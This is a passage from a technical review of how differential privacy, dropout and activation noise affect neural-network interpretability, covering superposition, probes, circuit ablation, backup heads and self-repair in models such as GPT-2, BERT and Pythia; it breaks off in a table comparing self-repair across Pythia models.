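Here γ is the share of training examples with the feature, and R is the length of the feature vector, ‖u‖, divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The clipping factor Λ is C / (‖u‖ + b), where C is the clipping threshold and b is the typical length of the background. For a fixed C and noise level, the privacy term is therefore proportional to (‖u‖ + b) / (γ‖u‖). The table applies this to the simulation's settings, where b = 2.

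| Feature | Length ‖u‖ | Share γ | Relative privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common | 4 | 44% | 3.4 |
| Class 1, rare | 2 | 22% | 9.1 |
| Class 2, common | 1.5 | 22% | 10.6 |
| Class 2, rare | 0.5 | 11% | 45.5 |

The term is 13 times as large for the last feature as for the first. An upper bound can be loose, but Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, and this bound also rises as R falls. In their simulation, the gaps between the four groups widened as they added noise.

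Clipping narrows the gap in this example. Without Λ, the ratio would be 32 rather than 13, because strong features produce larger gradients and clipping reduces those more. But Λ describes the largest possible gradients. Once a network classifies common examples well, their gradients shrink and are no longer clipped, so in practice clipping is likely to hurt rare features more than the formula suggests.

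Longer training does not solve the problem. By the same bound, the network learns the last feature in the table about a hundred times more slowly than the first. Every extra step also weakens the privacy guarantee, so a developer who wants to keep ε fixed must add more noise at each step. The privacy term grows with the square root of the number of steps.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Xu and Chen trained a private digit classifier at ε = 3, and the digits it got wrong were mostly badly written, but an ordinary classifier would probably struggle with those too. They also shrank the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs by adding borders and resizing the images. Accuracy fell from 58% to 46% with the widest borders, but shrinking an object also removes detail.

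None of this work measures interpretability. A model that never learns rare features has fewer features for an analyst to catalogue and might have less superposition, but the directions of the features it does learn may be noisier. It is unclear which effect would matter more to someone training an SAE.

### A BERT model trained on privatized text

Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2023), in *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, used probes to find out what Google's language model BERT loses under a different form of privacy protection, which adds noise to the text rather than to the gradients. They trained BERT from scratch in the ordinary way, once on the original text of Wikipedia and once on a privatized version.

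The privatizing procedure adds noise to each word's embedding and replaces the word with the vocabulary word closest to the result. For example, "anarchism is a political philosophy and movement" became "syndicalism situated a political pedagogy but movement". Arnold and colleagues used ε = 10, which is not comparable with the ε of DP-SGD because it applies to single words and the protection is weaker between words with very different embeddings.

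The private model was much worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 61.45 against 6.82 for the ordinary model. Arnold and colleagues took every pair among 5,000 sentences, measured how much each model's activations differed between the two sentences, and correlated the two models' sets of differences. Two ordinary BERT models with different starting weights had a correlation of 0.91, a baseline that the X-ray experiment lacked. The correlation between the private and ordinary models was 0.76. It was 0.90 at the word embeddings, close to the baseline, but fell to 0.68 in the layers that combine words with their context.

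They then trained new probes on each model. The table gives the private model's score minus the ordinary model's.

| Property | Change in probe score |
|---|---|
| Which words the sentence contains | +0.02 |
| Part of speech | −0.02 |
| Type of phrase | −0.02 |
| Type of entity (such as person or place) | −0.02 |
| Word order | −0.04 |
| Shape of the parse tree | −0.07 |
| Grammatical dependencies | −0.08 |
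| Semantic roles (such as who did what to whom) | −0.08 |
| Relations between entities | −0.12 |
| Root word of the sentence | −0.12 |
| Sentence length | −0.28 |

Probe scores fell little for most properties of individual words and more for relations between words. Sentence length was an exception, a simple surface property whose score fell the most. The scores followed similar curves across the layers of both models, so earlier findings about where BERT represents each property would roughly carry over.

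The losses probably have little to do with how readable the activations are. Replacing words one at a time destroys grammar, so many of the relations were no longer in the text for the model to learn. Most of the probing also used natural text, which the private model had never seen. DP-SGD leaves sentences intact, so its effects could be quite different.

Arnold and colleagues also found that the private model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, behaved more alike, especially in later layers. This redundancy could make ablation less informative.

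### Private fine-tuning

Developers often start from a model pretrained on public data and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, so most of the model's features come from ordinary training. In *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?*, Zhao, Yutong and Wang (2025) tested how well such features survive in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They took models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, privately fine-tuned them on part of CIFAR-10, and measured how well the activations at each layer separated the classes. Noise substantially reduced this separation when hyperparameters such as the learning rate were poorly chosen, especially under strong privacy. With well-chosen hyperparameters, the damage was limited and accuracy stayed high.

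Hyperparameters are a confounder, because a badly tuned private model may have poor representations that better settings would have avoided. However, good class separation shows only that the classes are easy to read from the activations, and other features may still have been lost.

When developers privately train only the last layer, the earlier layers produce exactly the same activations as before, so every probe and SAE fitted to them still works. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (2024) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which this gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning all layers, although the reverse can also happen. The paper also helps explain when the approach works by showing that the classification error does not grow with the number of dimensions if the pretrained features are close enough to an ideal arrangement in which the classes are cleanly separated.

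Pretraining helps much less if the private data need different features. Xu and Chen pretrained ResNet-18 on upright CIFAR-10 images and privately fine-tuned it on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees.

Representations can also look good because fine-tuning has barely changed them. In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) fine-tuned XLM-R, a language model that covers 100 languages, on two tasks at different levels of privacy. They tested whether the fine-tuned models still represented translations similarly by using a sentence's activations to find its translation. Non-private models did best, but the most private ones (ε = 1) came second, ahead of those with intermediate privacy. On one of the fine-tuning tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, no model at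 ε = 1 did much better than guessing. These models probably kept the similarity between translations from pretraining because they learned so little during fine-tuning.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

Another way to explain a prediction is to find the training examples responsible for it. The standard definition of an example's influence is how much the prediction would change if the developer retrained the model without it. Differential privacy limits this change. Suppose half of all training runs would produce a model that makes a certain prediction. If δ is zero, removing one example cannot lower that share below 0.5 / e^ε. The limit is 0.45 at ε = 0.1 and 0.18 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is about 0.0002, so the guarantee allows almost any drop.

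This conflict follows from the definition of privacy, so a better training algorithm cannot remove it. The definition does not require noisy attribution maps or weaker features, however, so better methods might avoid them.

Rust and Søgaard make the stronger claim that a model must become less instance-interpretable as it becomes more private. They call a model instance-interpretable if its most influential training example has far more influence than any other. But their proof implicitly holds the influence of the other examples fixed, and privacy limits the size of each example's influence, not the ratios between influences. Suppose removing one example lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.46, while removing any other lowers it only to 0.4999. The first example has 400 times as much influence as any other, yet these numbers are consistent with ε = 0.1.

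Finding that example would still take a lot of computation, because an analyst would need about 2,500 training runs with the example and as many without it to distinguish 0.50 from 0.46 reliably. Tracing a prediction to a group of examples is easier, because the guarantee weakens as the group grows. For 50 examples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(50ε). A fact that appears in many documents may therefore still be traceable, and may also still leak.

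Rust and Søgaard also estimated influence in their XLM-R models with TracInCP, which avoids retraining. It compares the gradients of two examples in several copies of the model saved during training, and gives a high score if learning from one would also have reduced the error on the other. They then measured how evenly influence was spread over translations of the same sentence, since an even spread makes it hard to single out one source.

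Influence was spread most evenly in the most private and the non-private models. It was more concentrated at intermediate privacy levels, so strengthening privacy did not steadily make tracing harder. Influence was also spread more evenly in models that represented translations similarly. The study does not directly test the theoretical limit, because it compares only translations and relies on gradients instead of retraining.

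### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

*PATCH*, by Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a circuit study of privately trained language models. They fine-tuned six models, with 117 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and searched for circuits that reproduce names, locations, and people's race or nationality. For each kind of information, they took 1,000 passages, swapped the personal detail for another of the same kind, and estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to predicting the original.

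In ordinary fine-tuned models, the resulting circuits had faithfulness above 0.75. Within each model, circuits for different kinds of information shared 54% to 96% of their components but only 23% to 50% of their connections. The researchers then ablated the connections most important for all three kinds. In GPT-2 Large, the share of personal details from the training data that an attacker could extract fell from 11% to 1.8%, and perplexity rose by less than one point. Fine-tuning the same model with DP-SGD at ε = 8 reduced the share only to 5.4% and raised perplexity from 9.1 to 12.0. However, ablation provides no formal privacy guarantee.

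Hughes and colleagues report that the leaking circuits persist in models fine-tuned with DP-SGD, based partly on overlap between circuits found under different defences. This overlap is weak evidence because all versions of a model started from the same pretrained weights, and Li and Subramani found considerable overlap even between circuits for different tasks.

Ablation provides better evidence. When the researchers ablated the connections in GPT-2 Small after private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the share of details an attacker could extract fell from about 2% to below 0.5%, while perplexity rose from 18.3 to 19.5. This suggests that the connections still contributed to leaks, though the researchers did not check whether removing the same number of random connections would have a similar effect. In GPT-2 Large, combining the two defences led the model to produce fewer personal details but, worryingly,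 about 80% of these were genuine, compared with about 40% before either defence.

The experiment shows that a standard circuit search can find useful targets in a privately fine-tuned model. It leaves open whether the search is harder than in an ordinary model, because Hughes and colleagues do not compare the size or faithfulness of circuits in the two. They also point out that their search used the private training data, and that the ε of the fine-tuning does not cover this use. An analyst who wants to preserve the privacy guarantee should use separate data to search for circuits.

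There is even less evidence about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). There appears to be no published study that trains SAEs on a language model trained with DP-SGD and compares them with SAEs for an ordinary model. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025) uses SAEs to alter features in a language model so that the model leaks less private information, but it does not study the effects of private training.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a suitable model, an open one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. None of its features come from non-private pretraining, so any loss of rare features should be easier to detect than in a privately fine-tuned model. But private models still perform worse than non-private ones, so the comparison would need a non-private model of the same size that predicts text about equally well, for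 example one whose training stopped early.

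## Dropout and random noise: how features are stored

DP-SGD adds noise to a network's gradients. Developers also add noise to its activations during training, usually to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The most common method is *dropout*. At each training step, dropout sets each neuron's output in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. After training, all the neurons stay on, and the developer scales down their outgoing weights so that later layers receive the same average signal as during training.

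Another method adds Gaussian noise to each activation. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, treat both methods as special cases of one framework. They report that noise can make activations sparser and less correlated, and can also spread information across a layer. Sparsity should make individual neurons easier to interpret, but spreading information out should make them harder to interpret.

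Dropout and random noise usually act from the start of training, so there is no earlier model whose analysis could be reused. The relevant question is how hard the finished network is to analyse from scratch.

### The trade-off under dropout

Suppose the dropout rate is 0.1 and a feature has strength 1. If the network stores the feature on one neuron, dropout erases it 10% of the time. The network could instead spread the feature equally across four neurons, using the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). Each surviving neuron then contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ to the feature's strength as read along that direction.

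| | One neuron | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feature untouched | 90% | 66% |
| Feature weakened | 0% | 34% |
| Feature wholly lost | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average squared error of the reading | 0.1 | 0.0325 |

Spreading the feature makes some damage more likely but total loss very rare, and it reduces the average error by about two-thirds.

However, other features may need the same neurons. Four features can share four neurons without interference if their directions are at right angles, as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½) are. Dropout makes them interfere. If only the first feature is present and the fourth neuron drops out, the reading for the second feature is 0.25 instead of zero. On average, this interference adds 0.0225 to the squared error for each of the three absent features. The total error is then 0.0325 + 3 × 0.0225 = 0.1, the same as when each feature has its own neuron.

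In this example, dropout does not favor either arrangement in a purely linear network. Which arrangement a network learns depends on other factors, such as whether a ReLU removes some of the interference, how often features occur together, and whether the layer has spare neurons.

### Redundant codes

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that noise favours redundant codes in which neurons respond to several features. They treat the network as a communication channel, with each layer sending a message to the next and dropout erasing part of it. Suppose a layer can carry C bits of information without noise. If its code has no redundancy, a dropout rate of D destroys a fraction D of the message at every layer, and after N layers about

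C(1 − D)^N

remains. With D = 0.1 and 12 layers, that is 28% of C. If the code is redundant, each layer can repair the damage before the next round of dropout. The network can then carry about C(1 − D), or 90% of C, through any number of layers.

Their proof of this limit relies on a dropped neuron always outputting zero. If the network never uses zero as a signal, every zero marks a dropped neuron, and later layers can use the zeros to locate and repair the missing parts of the message. The proof shows that suitable codes exist, but not that training will produce one. As a check, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout. They estimated that the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer.

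Such codes might use polysemantic neurons because they can then protect the same features with fewer neurons. A network could protect two features, a and b, against the loss of any one neuron by storing each twice, which takes four neurons. It could also use three neurons that carry a, b and a + b, the third of which responds to both features. If the first neuron drops out, the network can recover a by subtracting b from the sum.

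However, the capacity formula also allows simple copies, which would be redundant without being polysemantic. Redundancy therefore leads to polysemanticity only if neurons are scarce enough for efficiency to matter.

Marshall and Kirchner also trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, on CIFAR-10 images at different dropout rates. In each layer, they measured how the variance of the activations was divided among independent directions. In a highly redundant layer, a few directions account for most of the variance. Higher dropout rates generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions. They also made random projections of a layer's activations more informative about the input. Dropout may therefore make a layer easier to read as a whole, even if it makes single neurons harder to read.

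This experiment is good evidence of redundancy but does not show that the neurons became more polysemantic. Several copies of a monosemantic neuron would also concentrate the variance in a few directions.

### Toy models with dropout

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows what the features are. One has two hidden neurons and five features. Without dropout, the network stores all five features if they are sparse enough, and their directions form a regular pentagon. With a dropout rate of 0.4 on the hidden neurons, it stores at most four. These form two pairs of opposite directions, each along one neuron's axis.

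The triangle of features from the first section helps explain why dropout discourages tighter packing. Feature 2 has the direction (−0.5, 0.87). If the second neuron drops out, only (−0.5, 0) remains, and the readings for features 2 and 3 are both 0.25, which makes the two features indistinguishable. With opposite pairs along the axes, losing a neuron can erase a feature but never makes it look like another. Each neuron still responds to two features, but the sign of its activation shows which one is present.

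Dropout also reduced superposition in larger toy networks with 20 features and five hidden neurons, at least when the features were sparse. The dropout networks reconstructed their inputs less accurately, but this did not explain the reduction, because a network without dropout that was trained only until it performed equally badly still had much more superposition.

There are exceptions. When features differ in importance and are often present, dropout can make the network store the less important ones weakly, which creates overlap that ordinary training avoids. Low dropout rates can also slightly increase the number of features per dimension at some levels of sparsity.

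The dropout rate needed to align features with neurons also varies between experiments. A rate of 0.4 was enough in the five-feature network above, whose features differed in importance. In a separate experiment with sparse, equally important features, low rates pushed the feature directions away from the neurons' axes, and only rates above about 0.5 aligned them. The cause of this switch is unclear. Language models that use dropout typically have a rate of about 0.1, so they probably do not benefit from this alignment.

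### Fewer features on shared neurons

Bereska and colleagues used their SAE-based count of effective features to test how dropout affects small networks trained on three parity problems. In each problem, the network had to determine whether an odd number of four particular bits were on. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9.

The number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this is compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's result, even though polysemantic neurons are often taken as a sign of superposition. If each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, there is less room for other features, and the network stops storing the least useful ones. Its neurons can become more polysemantic while the network as a whole stores fewer features.

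Without redundancy, three neurons could store three features, one on each. The redundant three-neuron code above stores only two, yet one of its neurons responds to both. The coding argument implies that capacity falls from C to C(1 − D), and Marshall and Kirchner note that dropout damages densely packed codes as well as monosemantic ones.

Narrow networks lost the largest share of their features, which fits the idea that redundancy uses up limited capacity. But accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, and a network that solves less of its task may need fewer features anyway. An accuracy-matched control like the one in the toy models would help separate these explanations. Bereska and colleagues also did not measure how many features each neuron responded to, so their claim about polysemanticity remains untested. They describe the finding as preliminary.

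More polysemantic neurons make it harder to label neurons one at a time. But an SAE can find features that do not line up with neurons, and it has fewer to find if the network stores fewer.

### Gaussian noise and sparser neurons

Gaussian noise can have nearly the opposite effect on individual neurons. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from noisy versions. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active for any one image. When the network took pixels directly as input, many of its neurons learned to detect edges or small spots, much like cells in the early visual system.

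The ReLU explains much of this. When a neuron's input is far below zero, the ReLU keeps the neuron off and blocks the noise, but when the input is close to zero, noise sometimes switches the neuron on. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0.40 instead of 0 for an input of exactly 0, but only 0.0004 for an input of −3. Training therefore favours neurons that are clearly off for most inputs and clearly on for a few.

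Noise also favours specialised neurons. When two active neurons have similar input weights, they receive similar noise, so their errors can add up. Neurons that detect different patterns can reduce this problem.

Dropout and Gaussian noise probably have different effects because dropout removes everything a neuron carries, while Gaussian noise is equally large whether the neuron is strongly or weakly active. Spreading a feature over several neurons helps protect it from dropout, but it also weakens the signal in each neuron, so Gaussian noise can more easily switch the neuron off.

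Bricken and colleagues also trained small, three-block versions of GPT-2, adding Gaussian noise before each block's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. They later removed the noise and continued training. With noise of standard deviation 3, the share of active neurons was 6%, 2% and 13% in the three MLPs, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise. All the neurons remained in use, and the noise did not significantly affect final performance.

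Results were worse for AlexNet, an older image classifier. After training with noisy images, its accuracy on new images was about 62%, compared with 82% normally. Its activations were sparser, but mainly because many neurons had died, never activating for any input. Dead neurons effectively make a layer smaller, and the remaining neurons may be just as hard to interpret. In other networks, noise added only at a deeper layer had little effect, because the weights in earlier layers grew until the signal was much larger than the noise.

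Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might help remove polysemanticity, but their language-model experiment measured only how often neurons were active. A neuron that is active for 2% of tokens can still respond to several unrelated things, as long as each is rare.

### Incidental polysemanticity

Methods that favour sparse activations can cause several features to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity* with an *L1 penalty*, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the activations to the error that training minimises. They trained a small autoencoder, similar to the toy models above, on one feature at a time. It had at least as many neurons as features.

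At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Leaving out constant factors and interference from other features, each positive weight w then changes at the rate

(1 − L²) · w − λ,

where L is the length of the feature's direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is proportional to the weight, while the second is the same for all weights. If 1 − L² = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.01 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the direction approaches its full length of 1, larger and larger weights start to shrink, until the feature depends on a single neuron.

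The winner is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight, and two features can have the same winner. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron can represent one feature with positive values and the other with negative values. The ReLU at the output removes the wrong reading, so as long as the two features never occur together, sharing the neuron causes no error and training does not undo it.

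With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. The chance that a pair has the same winner is 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs, so there should be about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, this predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. The experiments matched this formula fairly well.

Widening the layer is therefore an inefficient remedy, since it takes roughly n² neurons to make sharing rare. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating each shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. Ideally, each copy would come to represent only one of the features, but they did not test this.

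In a published discussion of the work, a reader objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together in the training data. If both features on a neuron are present with strength 1, they cancel out and the network loses both. The reader predicted that if features occurred independently and often enough, training would eliminate most or all neuron sharing. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence should be measured. Even if each feature is present in only 5% of inputs, its partner would accompany it 5% of the time, which might be enough for training to separate them.

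Their later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), reports that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. If so, noise may concentrate each feature on fewer neurons without ensuring that each neuron represents only one feature.

It is unclear how common this is in larger networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the evidence comes from highly simplified settings, and that a neuron's responses alone are not enough to determine why it is polysemantic.

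### Image classifiers and language models

Tests on larger networks give mixed results. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated single units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each unit detects one pattern across the whole image. Ablating a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23%.

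Training the network with a dropout rate of 50% on the last convolutional layer left far fewer of that layer's units matching a recognisable concept. Single units also carried less information about particular classes. Both results would be expected if dropout spreads each feature over several units.

*Network Dissection* (2017) reports a different result for the same kind of network. The researchers compared the regions where each unit was active with regions that people had labelled as containing particular objects, textures and other concepts. Without dropout, the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. The results may differ because this network had dropout in its later, fully connected layers, while Zhou and colleagues applied it directly to the units they examined.

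Another experiment in *Network Dissection* shows why a network can lose interpretable units without becoming harder to analyse with other tools. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserved all the information in them, but 80% fewer distinct concepts matched single units afterwards. A probe can read a feature in any direction, so in a network trained with dropout it might still find concepts that no longer match single units.

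For language models, the best available evidence is less direct. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained BERT with a dropout rate of 0.1 and with no dropout, then tried to change facts the models had learned. They taught each model a new answer using some phrasings of a fact and tested it on other phrasings. MEND, an editing method that changes the model's weights, worked slightly but reliably better on the model trained without dropout. ReFT, which changes activations within a small subspace, worked equally well on both.

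Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so a weight edit may miss some. This fits the redundancy argument, but they did not look for the copies. The model trained without dropout was also better at predicting text, which may have made it easier to edit.

*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies Marshall and Kirchner's argument to large language models. But Marshall and Kirchner's own test on GPT-2 XL gives the argument little support. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1, yet the variance of the activations was spread over many directions in every layer, which suggests the code is fairly non-redundant. The test didn't compare the model with a version trained without dropout, so dropout may still have increased its redundancy.

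Nobody seems to have compared SAEs or circuits in language models pretrained with and without dropout. Liu and colleagues have released their models, so at least a small comparison is possible.

Dropout is less common in recent large language models. Developers often train these models on each text only once, so overfitting is a minor problem. Liu and colleagues also found that dropout made both BERT and Pythia models worse. But many interpretability methods were developed on GPT-2, which was trained with dropout. When one component of GPT-2 is ablated, others can compensate, and researchers suspect that dropout contributed to this redundancy. If it did, some findings about GPT-2 may not apply to models trained without dropout.

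## Backup components that hide the effect of ablation

Researchers often find circuits by ablating components one at a time and keeping those whose removal impairs the behaviour. But if a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them to produce the right answer, ablating either changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The usual check on a finished circuit is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's answers by itself. Either circuit would get a perfect score, so an analyst who had found only one could still miss the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Interpretability in the Wild* to argue that a circuit should also be complete, meaning that it should respond to further ablations in the same way as the full model. They had found such redundancy in GPT-2 Small and guessed that dropout had caused it.

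### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied the name-completion task from the first section, called *indirect object identification*. The sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model should finish it with "Mary". A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next word before converting these scores to probabilities. They measured success as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

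The circuit consists of 26 attention heads. Three groups do the main work:

1. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Two *negative name movers* also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. The circuit's 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's score after every other head was ablated.

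To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three known ones together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%, far less than expected, since these heads had seemed to write the answer. Other heads were now raising the logit for "Mary", and the researchers added the eight most influential to the circuit as *backup name movers*. Four of the eight had already resembled name movers before the ablation, while the rest had behaved in more varied ways, such as attending equally to both names.

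The circuit was incomplete even with the backups included. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's score and the full model's. A likely reason is that the model has further redundancy they didn't discover.

### Testing the dropout explanation

Dropout seemed a natural explanation for self-repair because it trains a network to keep working when parts of it are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether self-repair also occurs in a model trained without any form of dropout. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured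 how the contributions of later layers changed.

Later layers of the model partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

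McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still strengthen self-repair or have helped produce the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The experiment can't settle either possibility because it had no matching model trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward redundancy much as dropout does, but they have not tested this.

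The closest controlled comparisons involve translation models. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) describes English-German models trained from scratch at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At higher rates, more components could be removed without loss of performance. The researchers suggest redundancy as a possible reason, though a component may also be removable because it never did anything useful.

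Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, switched off whole attention heads at random during training, which is closer to what an analyst does in an ablation. They then removed the most important head in each layer, one at a time. Removing heads that connect the source sentence to the translation lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary model. So the models trained this way depended less on any one head. This could mean only that the work was spread more evenly across the heads from the start, without any head changing its behaviour after an ablation. The ordinary model also had dropout in its other layers, so the comparison was between two kinds of dropout.

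These results make it plausible that dropout contributes to redundancy. A direct test would be to ablate the name movers in two language models that differ only in dropout, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The paired Pythia models from Liu and colleagues, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, would be suitable if they can do the task after their fairly short training.

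### How the rest of the model compensates

Self-repair has at least three sources, and none of them obviously requires dropout.

One reason ablation can understate a component's effect is that other heads stop suppressing its output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it reduces the logit for a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. If an analyst ablates the name movers in the indirect-object task, the prediction of "Mary" becomes weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. The score therefore falls by less than the name movers had contributed. This reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in that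 task. The paper also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, so ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. As evidence, they observed the backup heads copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. But they note that some kinds of head, such as those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have backups.

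The third source is the rescaling that a model applies to its final activation, just before computing the logits, to bring it to a standard size. Ablating a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing that head lowers the logit to 9.5, and a 2% enlargement then raises it to 9.69. The measured loss is 0.31 rather than 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families and estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though the share varies widely.

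Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair has the same explanation, which is that ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. They took four language models that were judging whether statements were true, and gradually shifted the main neurons for this task from their values for a true statement to their values for a matching false one, or the reverse. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded in a nearly straight line, whereas backups that switch on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Most of the 68 contributed more to the right answer as the main signal weakened. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads behaved the same way.

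This describes copy suppression well but backup heads less well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup name mover directly contributed 0.07 to the score in the intact model and 0.21 after the main name movers were removed. Its contribution rose as the main signal disappeared, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but it was already slightly positive in the intact model, so there was no net opposition for the ablation to remove.

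If backups are already partly active, an analyst may be able to find them before ablating anything. In the same experiments, a measure based only on where heads attended ranked a backup above an ordinary head about 96% of the time. But not every behaviour seems to have such backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that several models use to process whether something is alive, then repeated the search and found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed one spread over many components.

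### Separating damage from harm

Compression can damage a circuit just as ablation does, and self-repair can hide that damage too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the indirect-object task with the equation

output harm = deficit − suppression release − backup response − normalization.

The deficit is the direct contribution to the score that the damaged heads lose, and the output harm is how far the score falls. Suppression release is the change in the copy-suppression heads, and the backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers. Normalization is the remainder, which comes from the final rescaling. The equation is true by definition, so the useful information is in the size of each term.

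In one test, Gupta and colleagues quantized the ten heads in Pythia-410M that contributed most to the right name, rounding their weights to four bits, or 16 possible values. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model made up the other 1.16 (68%). A developer who checked only the output would have seen less than a third of the loss. A description of the circuit from before quantization would also be out of date, because the model now relies less on the main heads and more on changes elsewhere.

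Gupta and colleagues made the rounding in this test deliberately bad by stretching the range of permitted values far beyond the range of the weights, which left fewer values where the weights were. They also kept the rest of the model, including the suppression heads, at full precision. The result shows that self-repair can hide damage from rounding, but not how much damage a well-designed quantizer would do. In a second test, they chose the permitted values to minimise rounding error, and 55% of the deficit in Pythia-410M reached the output, so the model still repaired nearly half of it.

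### Weaker repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough of the main heads to cause a deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410M model repaired the whole deficit and ended about 0.05 above its original score. The 12B model was left with a deficit of about 0.38 logits.

A second comparison, on 2,000 new prompts and with deficits of about 0.8, shows where the repair came from. All values are in logits.

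| Pythia model | Deficit | Suppression release | Backup response | Normalization | Output harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
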